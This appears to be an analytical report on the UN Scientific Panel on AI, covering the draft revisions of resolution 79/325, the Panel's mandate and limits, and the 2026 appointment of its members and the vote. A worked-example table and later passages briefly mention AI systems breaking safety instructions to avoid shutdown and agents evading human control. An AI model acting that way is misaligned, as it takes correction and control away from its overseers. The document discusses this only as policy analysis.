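The Plenary stayed in the draft for less than three weeks. On 4 June, after three more readings, the co-facilitators issued Rev2 of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, which removed the Plenary and the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would hold an open call, give "due consideration" to nominations by states and others, and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Voters normally accept or reject a closed list as a whole, so the Assembly could not have replaced individual names.

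States' role in reporting and in the Dialogue also shrank. The Panel would update the Assembly once a year instead of reporting twice a year to the Plenary. The declaration was dropped, and the Assembly would instead include a chapter on AI governance in its 2027 review of the Compact. The co-facilitators also added "non-prescriptive" to the description of the yearly report, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

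Rev2 was weaker on conflicts of interest too. The zero draft said candidates "shall provide" full disclosure of their interests. Rev2 only encouraged them to, although it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts and extended the request to members already serving. Rev3 made disclosure mandatory again, changing "encourages" to "requires".

In their cover letter to the draft, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described parts of it as "bridging proposals" on points where delegations disagreed. They planned to put the text under silence procedure soon after a single meeting on 11 June. But the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft, according to the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2025). The bloc wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and it stressed that states should have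 the primary role in governing AI.

The co-facilitators could hardly finish the negotiations without the support of a bloc that made up more than two-thirds of the Assembly. The bloc could easily have won a vote, but it also had reason to avoid one. Panel members from poorer countries would probably depend on voluntary contributions for their travel, and the richer states were among the obvious donors.

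### Rev3, Rev4 and the last changes

In Rev3, dated 24 June, the co-facilitators moved partly back towards the bloc's position. They restored the phrase "balanced geographic representation" from the Compact, raised the number of Panel updates to the Assembly to as many as two a year, and dropped the word "closed" from the Secretary-General's list. They added high-performance computing to the capacity-building part of the Dialogue's agenda, and also added open-source software, open data and open AI models to the agenda. Under this draft, states would also negotiate a separate resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review.

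Rev3 added several limits on membership. No more than two members could share a nationality, and nobody employed by the UN system could serve. The nationality limit would most affect the United States and China, which could otherwise fill many seats on expertise alone. Rev3 was also the first draft to exclude military AI explicitly. The zero draft had not mentioned the subject, and Rev2 had mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact.

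The separate resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In Rev4, dated 17 July, the co-facilitators replaced it with a declaration of "common understandings" that governments would negotiate and that companies and other groups could also endorse. They also deleted the reference to nominations by states and changed the limit of two members per nationality to two per affiliation, which would have removed the cap on members from any one country. A new instruction to consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development partly offset these two changes, but on the choice of members Rev4 was closer to what the richer states wanted.

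Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called this the "final draft" and put it under silence procedure the same day, with a deadline of 1 p.m. on 18 July. That gave governments about a day, compared with 72 hours for the third revision of the Compact. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copy of the UN's list of documents, includes a later draft, Rev5, dated 1 August. At least one delegation had therefore probably objected, but no public document names it.

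The differences between Rev4 and the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), suggest what the remaining objections were about. The adopted text restored nominations by states but not the words "and other nominations", which had accompanied them in Rev2 and Rev3, so it singles out governments' candidates slightly more than those drafts did. The limit of two members now applied to both nationality and affiliation. The adopted text also dropped the declaration and kept only the "common understandings". The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations among governments to agree on these as an input to the review.

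The wording suggests a trade in which the Group of 77 recovered part of its role in nominations and states wary of new global rules got a softer result from the Dialogue, though there may have been several separate bargains. The table lists the main changes. The Rev1 column follows CADE's summaries, and a dash marks a point they do not cover.

| | Zero draft, 19 March | Rev1, 15 May | Rev2, 4 June | Rev3, 24 June | Rev4, 17 July | Resolution 79/325, 26 August |
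|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Expert Committee of 20, Advisory Committee of 40 | Panel of 40, plus a Plenary on AI for states | Panel of 40 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 40 |
| Who selects | Secretary-General appoints the 20, Assembly elects the 40 | Appointment committee of 20, half elected by states | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's closed list | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | As Rev3 | As Rev3 |
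| Nominations by states | Yes, for the Expert Committee, alongside others | For ten of the selectors | "Due consideration", alongside others | As Rev2 | Not mentioned | "Due consideration"; others not mentioned |
| Nationality and affiliation limits | None, but equal regional shares of the Advisory Committee | — | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
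| Disclosure of interests | Required at nomination | — | Encouraged, at nomination and during the term | Required, at nomination and during the term | As Rev3 | As Rev3 |
| Reporting to the Assembly | None | Twice a year, to the Plenary | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | — | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | As Rev4 |
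| Political outcome of the Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | Declaration in years when it meets in New York | Chapter in the 2027 review | Separate resolution before the review | Negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

States had also disagreed over which UN bodies should supply the staff. The zero draft named the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO. Rev2 named none, and from Rev3 the text referred to a working group of many UN agencies. According to Oweke, states were unwilling to put the technology office in charge. He also describes the resolution as vague and a product of political expediency, because governments could not agree on fuller principles for how the Panel should operate. That criticism is fair about working methods but less fair about membership, because the membership rules became more detailed during the negotiations.

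### The adoption meeting of 26 August

Before the Assembly considered the draft for adoption, a UN official read out a cost estimate of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel and several activities whose costs could not yet be estimated. Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the text. No delegation objected, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

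Nine delegations spoke afterwards, beginning with Costa Rica on behalf of both co-facilitators. Few of the others were fully satisfied. Denmark said the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the European Union was not entirely satisfied with the text, though it was pleased to join the consensus. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China. The official version of the speech (Group of 77 and China, 2025) called the outcome balanced but warned other states not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, the first of which was capacity building. The group also thanked Kenya, which had negotiated on its behalf for eight months.

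Iran went further and said the bloc's key priorities had been "largely disregarded". That is true of the plenary and the fellowships. Instead of fellowships, the resolution only encourages donors to help with travel. But Iran's claim is too strong for the other priorities, since the final text includes nominations by states, updates to the Assembly as often as Rev1 would have required, and one round of consultations among governments on points of agreement.

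In its speech, the United Kingdom said it interpreted the nationality limit as serving only geographic balance, not as entitling any country to a seat or any delegation to a part in choosing members. Iran took nearly the opposite position, saying that the selection must remain firmly under the authority of member states. Both governments had just agreed to the same paragraph, in which the phrase "due consideration" is loose enough to fit both positions.

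Russia and China welcomed the resolution. Russia stressed that the Panel and the Dialogue must keep strictly to non-military matters, because governments already discussed military AI elsewhere. It also wanted ITU to lead on technical standards. China said it hoped both bodies would start work soon, and mentioned its proposal from the previous month for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Argentina disassociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact. A state that disassociates itself lets the consensus stand but puts on record that it does not accept the text, or some part of it.

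The United States let the text pass but objected to parts of it. Its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus, then rejected "global governance" of AI and warned that heavy regulation stifles innovation and could increase censorship. The delegate described the Panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process" and opposed the consultations on common understandings as unnecessary and likely to make the Dialogue less frank. The United States disassociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3, but not from the creation of the Panel.

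The UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* omits this speech and reports only the Group of 77 and European Union speeches on the AI resolution. It does report that the United States asked for a recorded vote that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against that text, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions. Its delegates were evidently willing to force a vote and lose alone, but they chose not to do so over the Panel. Less than six months later, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the United States did ask for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

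## The Panel's tasks and limits in resolution 79/325

States approved the Panel's tasks without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the library record of the UN General Assembly. The recorded vote in February 2026, almost six months later, was on who would serve on the Panel. Accounts of the Panel often conflate the two decisions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, for example, describes the appointments as the launch of a "newly created" body, although it adds that a 2025 resolution established the Panel. The distinction matters when interpreting the February vote because a government could object to the proposed members and still accept the mandate.

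The Panel's mandate in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 is short. Paragraph 1 contains almost all of the Panel's tasks, and the preamble contains the limit on military work. Paragraphs 9 and 12 cover capacity building and the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. The other paragraphs deal with conflicts of interest, selection, the Dialogue, staff and funding.

### The yearly report and the other duties

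Under paragraph 1(a), members must issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, in one summary report a year. Synthesising research means combining the results of many studies into one account. Analysing it also lets members judge which studies are sound, or why two of them disagree. Neither task includes running new experiments or surveys.

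Earlier texts left the Panel more room for new research. The United Nations Elements Paper included "targeted research", and the zero draft provided for "analysis" without tying it to existing work, which prompted ICC's objection. The resolution does not explicitly ban new research, but leaving it off the list of products has much the same effect. Members can still do research in their own jobs, and the Panel can cite any experiments they publish, as it can anyone else's.

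The resolution does not define "research", and members have read the word broadly. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites preprints, a Google blog post and Reuters news stories as well as journal articles. This is reasonable in a field where much of the important evidence is never published in a journal, but readers have to check what kind of source supports each claim. The word "capabilities" was in the zero draft but is not in the resolution. Members still cover AI's capabilities at length, and it is hard to see how they could assess risks without doing so.

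Members must also elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. The Panel updates the Assembly "up to twice a year", with no minimum, in sessions where the co-chairs hear states' views. Governments can criticise the Panel's work there, but members do not have to change it in response. Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly on 19 June 2026. At a press briefing on 1 July, Bengio recalled that delegations had asked many questions about the concentration of power and the divide between countries with and without advanced AI, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

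In the preliminary report, the Panel's members said they were ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Paragraph 1 of the resolution has no procedure for adding tasks, so states would probably need to pass another resolution. If members took instructions less formally, they would weaken their claim to independence.

The Panel's last duty is to present its annual report at the Dialogue. The resolution does not require it to publish the report beforehand, though it is commonly described as doing so. That idea comes from the Elements Paper, which proposed publication "in advance of the Global Dialogue". The zero draft called only for the Panel to present its findings there. Guterres's statement on the day of adoption, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025), also mentions only presentation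 at the Dialogue.

By the time Guterres announced the 40 members, publishing a report before the July meeting had become a goal, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. The members met that goal with five days to spare. Releasing the report on the morning of 6 July would also have met it, but delegations would not have had time to read the report before discussing it.

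The resolution also omits the Elements Paper's provision for publication in all six official UN languages. The web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six, but the full text only in English and French.

### Briefs, working groups and outside experts

Panel members issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary, so no government can order or block one. The resolution refers ambiguously to one annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of the report. The Elements Paper treated them as separate papers, and members have done the same. The preliminary report listed possible subjects, including child safety, the environment, space and financial markets, but the first brief instead covered an incident that summer.

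Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution doesn't call for less scrutiny, since it applies the same principles of "scientific credibility and rigour" to both. Producing briefs quickly may require a lighter review, but members would be choosing to make that trade-off.

Members may also form working groups and consult outside experts "informally". This probably means that outsiders can advise but not hold a formal role in the assessments, so the 40 members do most of the work. The IPCC, by contrast, recruits hundreds of scientists as authors. Ressa said the Panel's members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half.

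### What "non-prescriptive" means

The resolution does not define "policy-relevant" or "non-prescriptive", and conditional advice falls between evidence and recommendation. For example, members might write that a government wanting fewer deepfakes would do better with one measure than another. This is most likely non-prescriptive if studies support the comparison, because it leaves the choice of goal to the government.

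The word first appeared in Rev2, the draft that also removed the Plenary on AI, as CADE noted. Governments may have accepted the loss of a standing forum for commenting on the Panel's work in return for an assurance that the Panel would not tell them what to do. This is a guess from the timing, and no public record confirms such a trade.

Read literally, "non-prescriptive" describes only the annual report, so a member could argue that a separate brief may contain recommendations. The Panel's *FAQ* rules this out by stating that the Panel will not "prescribe policy" at all.

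Members came close to giving policy advice several times in the preliminary report. In the chapter on human rights and democracy, they wrote that the "most urgent governance shift required" was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. "Required" is hard to read as anything but advice. They also called for more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That suggestion is awkward coming from a UN body, particularly one that the Assembly created together with a UN dialogue on AI.

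The Panel's members decide for themselves what counts as prescription. According to the FAQ, the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, and the resolution has no complaints procedure. Governments that disagree can object in the General Assembly or wait until they decide on the Panel's future.

### No power to regulate or to demand information

The Panel cannot make or enforce rules, even without an explicit ban in the resolution, because the Assembly gave it no such task and could not itself impose AI rules on states.

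The resolution also has no provision on access to information. Members have no right to inspect a model or see a company's safety tests. They can ask questions, and informal consultation presumably covers conversations with company staff, but no company or government has to answer. Ressa said at the July briefing that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

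### The exclusion of military AI

The preamble confines the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". A preamble normally gives context, while the numbered paragraphs give instructions, so this limit is arguably weaker in law than the others. The drafting history suggests that states meant it seriously. Rev3 excluded military AI only from the resolution itself, but in the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July the co-facilitators extended the exclusion to the work of both bodies.

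Members treat the limit as binding. They left military applications and lethal autonomous weapons out of the preliminary report, along with chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". But they discussed chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, and listed it among the subjects on which there is little evidence. They therefore decided what to exclude based on who uses a technology and for what purpose.

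The exclusion of military matters works well for clear cases and badly for mixed ones. The resolution does not define "military", so it is hard to say whether the exclusion would cover a civilian intelligence agency breaking into a foreign power grid. Military matters are also hard to avoid in conversation. At the July briefing, Bengio included military power among the things that could become "a tool of domination" if a few countries pulled far ahead in AI.

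### A worked example: AI agents and human control

A government might ask whether AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) can evade human control. The table sorts some possible answers and actions, all with illustrative wording.

| Statement or action | Within the mandate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown" | Yes | Summarises existing research |
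| "No method can yet guarantee that an agent will follow instructions" | Yes | Describes the limits of the evidence |
| "If governments want early notice of failures, incident reporting has helped in aviation" | Probably | Links a measure to a goal that governments choose |
| "Governments should ban agents that resist shutdown" | No | Recommends a policy |
| The Panel tests an unreleased model for resistance to shutdown | No | Original research, and no right of access to the model |
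| "A criminal group could lose control of an agent that finds software flaws" | Yes | Civilian risk |
| "An army could lose control of an agent that it uses to attack enemy networks" | No | Military purpose |

Members made versions of the first two statements in July. In September they gave more detail, but stayed within the mandate on the hardest point. According to the United Nations, their brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

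Testing before release is a harder case. In July, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before companies release them. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the Panel's role. Asked later about urgency, Ressa mentioned independent third-party assessment, national safety institutes and incident reporting. The mandate allows the Panel to list options, but listing them in answer to a question about what governments should do is close to giving advice.

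The resolution restricts the Panel's assessments but leaves members free to speak for themselves. Bengio said that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the UN. The distinction is less clear when the UN publishes a member's opinion. In its press release on the September brief, the UN quotes one member, the AI engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

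Under this limit, the Panel can study dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, but not their military use. The preliminary report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model helped find old flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and notes that attackers and defenders can use the same ability. If researchers found that such a model sometimes evades its operators, members could report the finding even if an army had bought the model, but they could not assess what the army does with it. The finding would be as relevant to a defence ministry as to a hospital, but the ministry would have to work out for itself what it meant for military use.

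### Capacity building and renewal

The Group of 77 got fairly little from paragraph 9 on capacity building, the first of its core priorities. The Assembly "stresses" that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue will inform and improve capacity building, and "encourages" UN agencies to take that work into account when they do research, report on progress and help individual countries.

Rev2 had no such clause. Rev3, the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June, added a decision that the work of both bodies "shall contribute" to this effort alongside the agencies. That wording could have involved the Panel in research and practical assistance. In Rev4, the co-facilitators used weaker verbs and left the practical work to the agencies, and states kept that version.

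The Panel therefore has no duty to train officials or supply computing power, and the clause provides no money. Its members can contribute information. They report, for example, that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An official could use that finding to argue for a budget, but the country would still need people to do the assessments. Guterres said in July that he would soon make separate proposals on capacity.

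Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" of both bodies during the high-level review of the Compact. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, Rev2, stated that both "shall be reviewed". The change made the discussion optional but its possible outcome more serious, because a decision on continuation can end in closure rather than the small repairs that can follow a review.

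If the Assembly makes no further decision, the Panel will probably continue, since the resolution sets no end date. But there would be no clear instructions for filling its 40 seats after February 2029, because paragraph 3 describes only one round of selection and the resolution omits the zero draft's rule that members could serve a second term.

The review falls in the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Members will then have about five to 17 months left in their term, so states could rewrite the mandate while the members are still serving. This gives members a reason not to anger governments in the 2027 report, and disclosing interests does not address this pressure.

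### Is the mandate too weak?

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published after Rev2 but before the resolution was adopted, reported serious concerns about whether the Panel and the Dialogue would live up to their promise. At the July 2026 briefing, an AFP reporter compared the Panel to the IPCC, which had spent years explaining climate science to governments, and said "it didn't work". The reporter asked whether a panel that makes no recommendations would face the same limit.

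The Panel's own findings make the worry more serious. Members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it exists. A panel that can only summarise research adds to the delay because it has to wait for others to do the studies. Ressa said the figures in the July report ran only through May, and that this already felt like a while ago.

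Such a panel is also limited by gaps in existing research. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which skews it towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. According to the preliminary report, the evidence on AI's economic effects leans towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Choosing members from every region helps the panel notice these gaps, but it cannot summarise research on poorer countries that has not been done.

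A different criticism is that neutrality can hide political choices. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on it will leave them out too. The definition does omit them, but elsewhere in the Panel's report, members trace harm to "design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio quotes with approval. The fault is more in the report than in the mandate, since naming who builds a system is factual rather than prescriptive.

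Bengio defends the mandate mainly on the grounds that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said that making recommendations would make the members' work very politicised, so the UN gave the policy discussion to the Dialogue. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it does not prescribe policy. The events of August 2025 partly support them. The United States rejected global governance of AI but let the resolution pass, and it would probably have been less willing to accept a panel with a mandate to recommend regulation.

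The comparison with the IPCC gives each side less support than it seems to. Bengio cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep science and policy apart. But the IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, and the wrangling happens because governments have to approve the summaries. The UN Panel is protected from this because governments do not approve its reports, which would still be true if members could make recommendations. The AFP reporter's example is also weak, because governments already had proposals for cutting emissions.

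*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from Oxford researchers, proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, to combine scientific rigour with "political legitimacy and policy impact". This would have connected governments more closely to the findings, but reduced the distance from politics that Bengio values.

The case for withholding recommendations is good, and fairly little is lost because plenty of other people make them. The lack of access to information is harder to defend. Neither co-chair's argument justifies it, and when a reporter asked what would improve the evidence, Ressa put access for independent evaluators first. A right to request companies' safety-test results would not make the Panel prescriptive. The Assembly could add this right at the high-level review, although companies could still refuse unless national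 laws required them to answer.

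## The appointment of the 40 members in February 2026

The Panel was created on 26 August 2025 but had no members for almost six months. Under paragraph 3 of resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General had to run an open call and recommend 40 people for the 40 seats, and the General Assembly had to appoint them. Because the list would have only one name per seat, states would have no spare candidates to choose from.

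### The selection rules and the open call

The UN General Assembly asked Guterres to choose members based on "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. He also had to take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. The Assembly did not rank or quantify these criteria, so it would be hard to prove that any plausible list broke them. The other rules are that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and that UN employees cannot serve.

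Guterres told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that he would soon open the call for candidates, and he urged every state to nominate "eminent, diverse experts", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The call opened the next day and closed on 31 October. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* lists three areas of expertise: AI itself, including its safety; its uses in fields such as health, agriculture and transport; and related subjects such as ethics, economic effects and international law. The posts were unpaid, and applicants had to fill in an online form and email a CV of up to three pages, in English. The published instructions had no separate route for governments, so candidates backed by a state had to apply like everyone else.

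According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said the 40 were selected after "independent review" by ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The review was presumably independent of governments but not of the UN, since the same three bodies now help staff the Panel's secretariat. Guterres did not explain how the reviewers scored candidates or how many they shortlisted.

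The UN Secretary-General announced the list of 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, promising that the Panel would help the world separate "fact from fakes, and science from slop", IISD reported. States had eight days to study the list before the vote.

### Who the members are

The list met the numerical limits on membership. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Princeton University and ETH Zurich also have two members each, the maximum for any affiliation. The list is nearly balanced by gender, with 19 women and 21 men.

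Geographic balance is less clear, because the resolution doesn't define it. The table compares the members' nationalities with two simple definitions: equal seats for each of the UN's five regional groups, and seats in proportion to each group's number of states. It counts Türkiye and the United States in the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

| Regional group | States | Seats if equal | Seats if proportional to states | Actual members |
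|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

The Western group has far more members than either definition would give it, and Latin America and Eastern Europe have fewer. Allocating seats by population would produce another distribution, since India and China have over a third of the world's people and three members between them. Still, 19 of the 40 members come from the Group of 77 and China, and a panel chosen on publications alone would probably have had fewer. The UN has not broken down the 2,600 applications by region in its FAQ or announcements, so the imbalance could have come from who applied, how the reviewers chose, or both.

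The members are also less geographically spread than their nationalities suggest. Four of the eight African members work at universities in Europe or North America: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. At least eight members hold or have held posts at American universities, although only two are American.

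Where members work matters most for the poorest countries. Four members come from states that the UN classes as least developed (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda), and only Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, seems to work mainly in her own. Researchers abroad often keep close ties with home, and Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a panel that is supposed to reflect "varying levels of technological development" would be stronger with more people who deal every day with scarce computing power and unreliable data. States could have required this kind of balance by adding a rule about residence to paragraph 3, but it contains none.

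Most members are computer scientists, and the rest come from a fairly wide range of fields. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist from Türkiye, studies radiation in space. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom works on children's rights online, and Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium is a philosopher of technology. Leslie Teo of Singapore, formerly chief economist of the investment fund GIC, leads the development of an open-source language model for South-East Asia.

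The UN biographies include only one economist, Teo, a small number for a body that has to assess how AI affects jobs and growth. None of the biographies mentions legal training. Only a few mention work on the safety or alignment of AI systems, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Qinghua Lu of Australia and Maximilian Nickel of Germany.

At least three-quarters of the members have university posts, some alongside other jobs. Four work for large American technology companies. Joëlle Barral of France is a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN’s AI panel*. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce. Wang Jian of China founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab. No member works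 for OpenAI or Anthropic. The business groups that commented on the drafts in 2025 had wanted industry experience on the Panel. These appointments provide it, but they also raise an obvious question about conflicts of interest.

It is not clear how much weight government nominations carried. At least two of the 40 members had government backing. Mexico told the Assembly that it had supported the nomination of Carlos Coello Coello, a computer scientist who works on optimisation algorithms, and Ukraine described the Russian member as Russia's nominee. The UN's public list does not show whether governments put forward any of the others.

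### The vote of 12 February

The Assembly took up the list on the afternoon of 12 February, under an agenda item on appointments. It had just appointed an American and a Mexican to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel.

The presiding officer put the 40 names to the Assembly "as a whole", according to the UN's automatic transcript. No delegation at the meeting asked for a separate vote on any candidate. In practice, states voted on a closed list, although in June 2025 the co-facilitators had removed the word "closed" from the description of the Secretary-General's list, which seemed to leave room for states to reject individuals.

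The vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, the United Nations reported. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). If the list had failed, the Panel would still have had its mandate under resolution 79/325, but no members.

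Those votes and abstentions account for 121 of the UN's 193 members, so 72, more than a third, have no recorded position. Delegations miss votes for ordinary reasons, such as a clash with another meeting, and a state that falls two years behind on its UN contributions can lose its vote. The same meeting opened with a notice that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to avoid this. The missing states probably did not oppose the list. Uruguay had just endorsed it on behalf of the 134 members of the Group of 77 and China, and even if all 117 votes in favour had come from that bloc, 15 of its members would have no recorded position. The true number must be much higher, because many European states also voted in favour.

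The vote shows that almost no country was willing to join the American objection in public, but it is weaker evidence of enthusiasm. Paraguay and Tunisia, both members of the Group of 77, broke with the group's position, but neither explained why at the meeting.

### The American objections

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, spoke before the vote. She began with the American programme for exporting AI, which she said "enables sovereignty" for the countries that buy it, and then turned to the Panel.

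She argued mainly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that the organisation should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, the Pact and the Compact had "erroneously mandated" the Panel and would both lead to UN regulation of AI. She warned that such regulation could stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

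Most of this is an argument against a regulator, but the Panel cannot regulate anything or take authority from any state. A better argument would be about influence. Assessments from an official UN body may shape which rules governments consider reasonable, and the "common understandings" due from the 2027 Dialogue could be a first step towards agreed norms. A government that opposes any global rules therefore has some reason to object early. But this would be a reason to contest how states use the Panel's findings. It doesn't show that reviewing published research is beyond the competence of the UN, whose bodies have sponsored reviews of climate science since 1988.

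Lovelace also objected to how Guterres chose the members. She said that the process was not transparent, that he had not adequately consulted states and UN agencies, and that governments had too little time to find candidates "who would represent their core interests".

The complaint about time is partly fair, since five weeks is short for a government to consult its universities and ministries, and eight days is short for examining 40 people. The complaint about transparency is also partly fair, because Guterres published his criteria but not the reasoning behind his choices. The complaint about agencies is weaker, because ITU and UNESCO both reviewed the candidates. The phrase about core interests doesn't fit the Panel that states created, because its members serve in their personal capacity and are not supposed to represent any government's interests.

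### The replies

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, was the only other delegation to speak before the vote. It welcomed the list and recognised the Secretary-General's efforts on geographic representation. The official text of the speech also regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". The bloc had pushed for a larger role for states in choosing the members and had not got all it wanted, so its support was not guaranteed, but it had fewer objections once it saw the names.

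Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, gave the most direct answer to the argument about sovereignty. Its representative said that AI creates interdependence and that "no State can build by itself" the governance it requires. He also quoted the Spanish prime minister as saying that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable". The reply is reasonable if the concern is harm that crosses borders, such as cyberattacks, but it would not persuade a government that prefers to handle such problems with allies, and Lovelace had said that the United States would work with "like-minded nations".

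Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea. It did not mention the American speech. It called the Panel "high-level and balanced" and urged members to protect the independence on which their legitimacy would depend. The United Kingdom made a similar statement and asked the members to publish their working procedures. Most of the United States' usual partners therefore did not side with it.

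Some of the Panel's supporters seemed to want a different body from the one described in the resolution. China looked forward to "analysis and recommendations", although the members have no mandate to recommend policy. It also asked them to treat capacity building as a core issue and not to take any single governance concept as the standard. Iran, which in August had wanted states to keep authority over the selection, said again that the process should be "intergovernmental in its nature". Neither government made these wishes a condition of its support.

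Mexico defended the selection most warmly, though it was not a neutral judge because its own candidate, Coello Coello, had just won a seat. Its representative praised the balance of disciplines and regions, expressed pride in Coello Coello's selection, and regretted the vote.

### How the American position changed

The Trump administration opposed global governance of AI throughout, but did not always treat the Panel as a form of it. In August 2025 its delegate rejected global governance but let resolution 79/325 pass, and described the Panel fairly neutrally as a scientific process.

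Four weeks later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed a Security Council debate on AI. He said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and described "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress. Earlier in the meeting, Bengio had warned the Council that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

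The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* found a change in the American tone. But the debate was about international peace and security, and Kratsios did not mention the Panel, so his speech is evidence of a general policy, not of a decision to oppose the appointments. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, the Assembly held its own meeting the next day on AI governance, which did not cover military questions.

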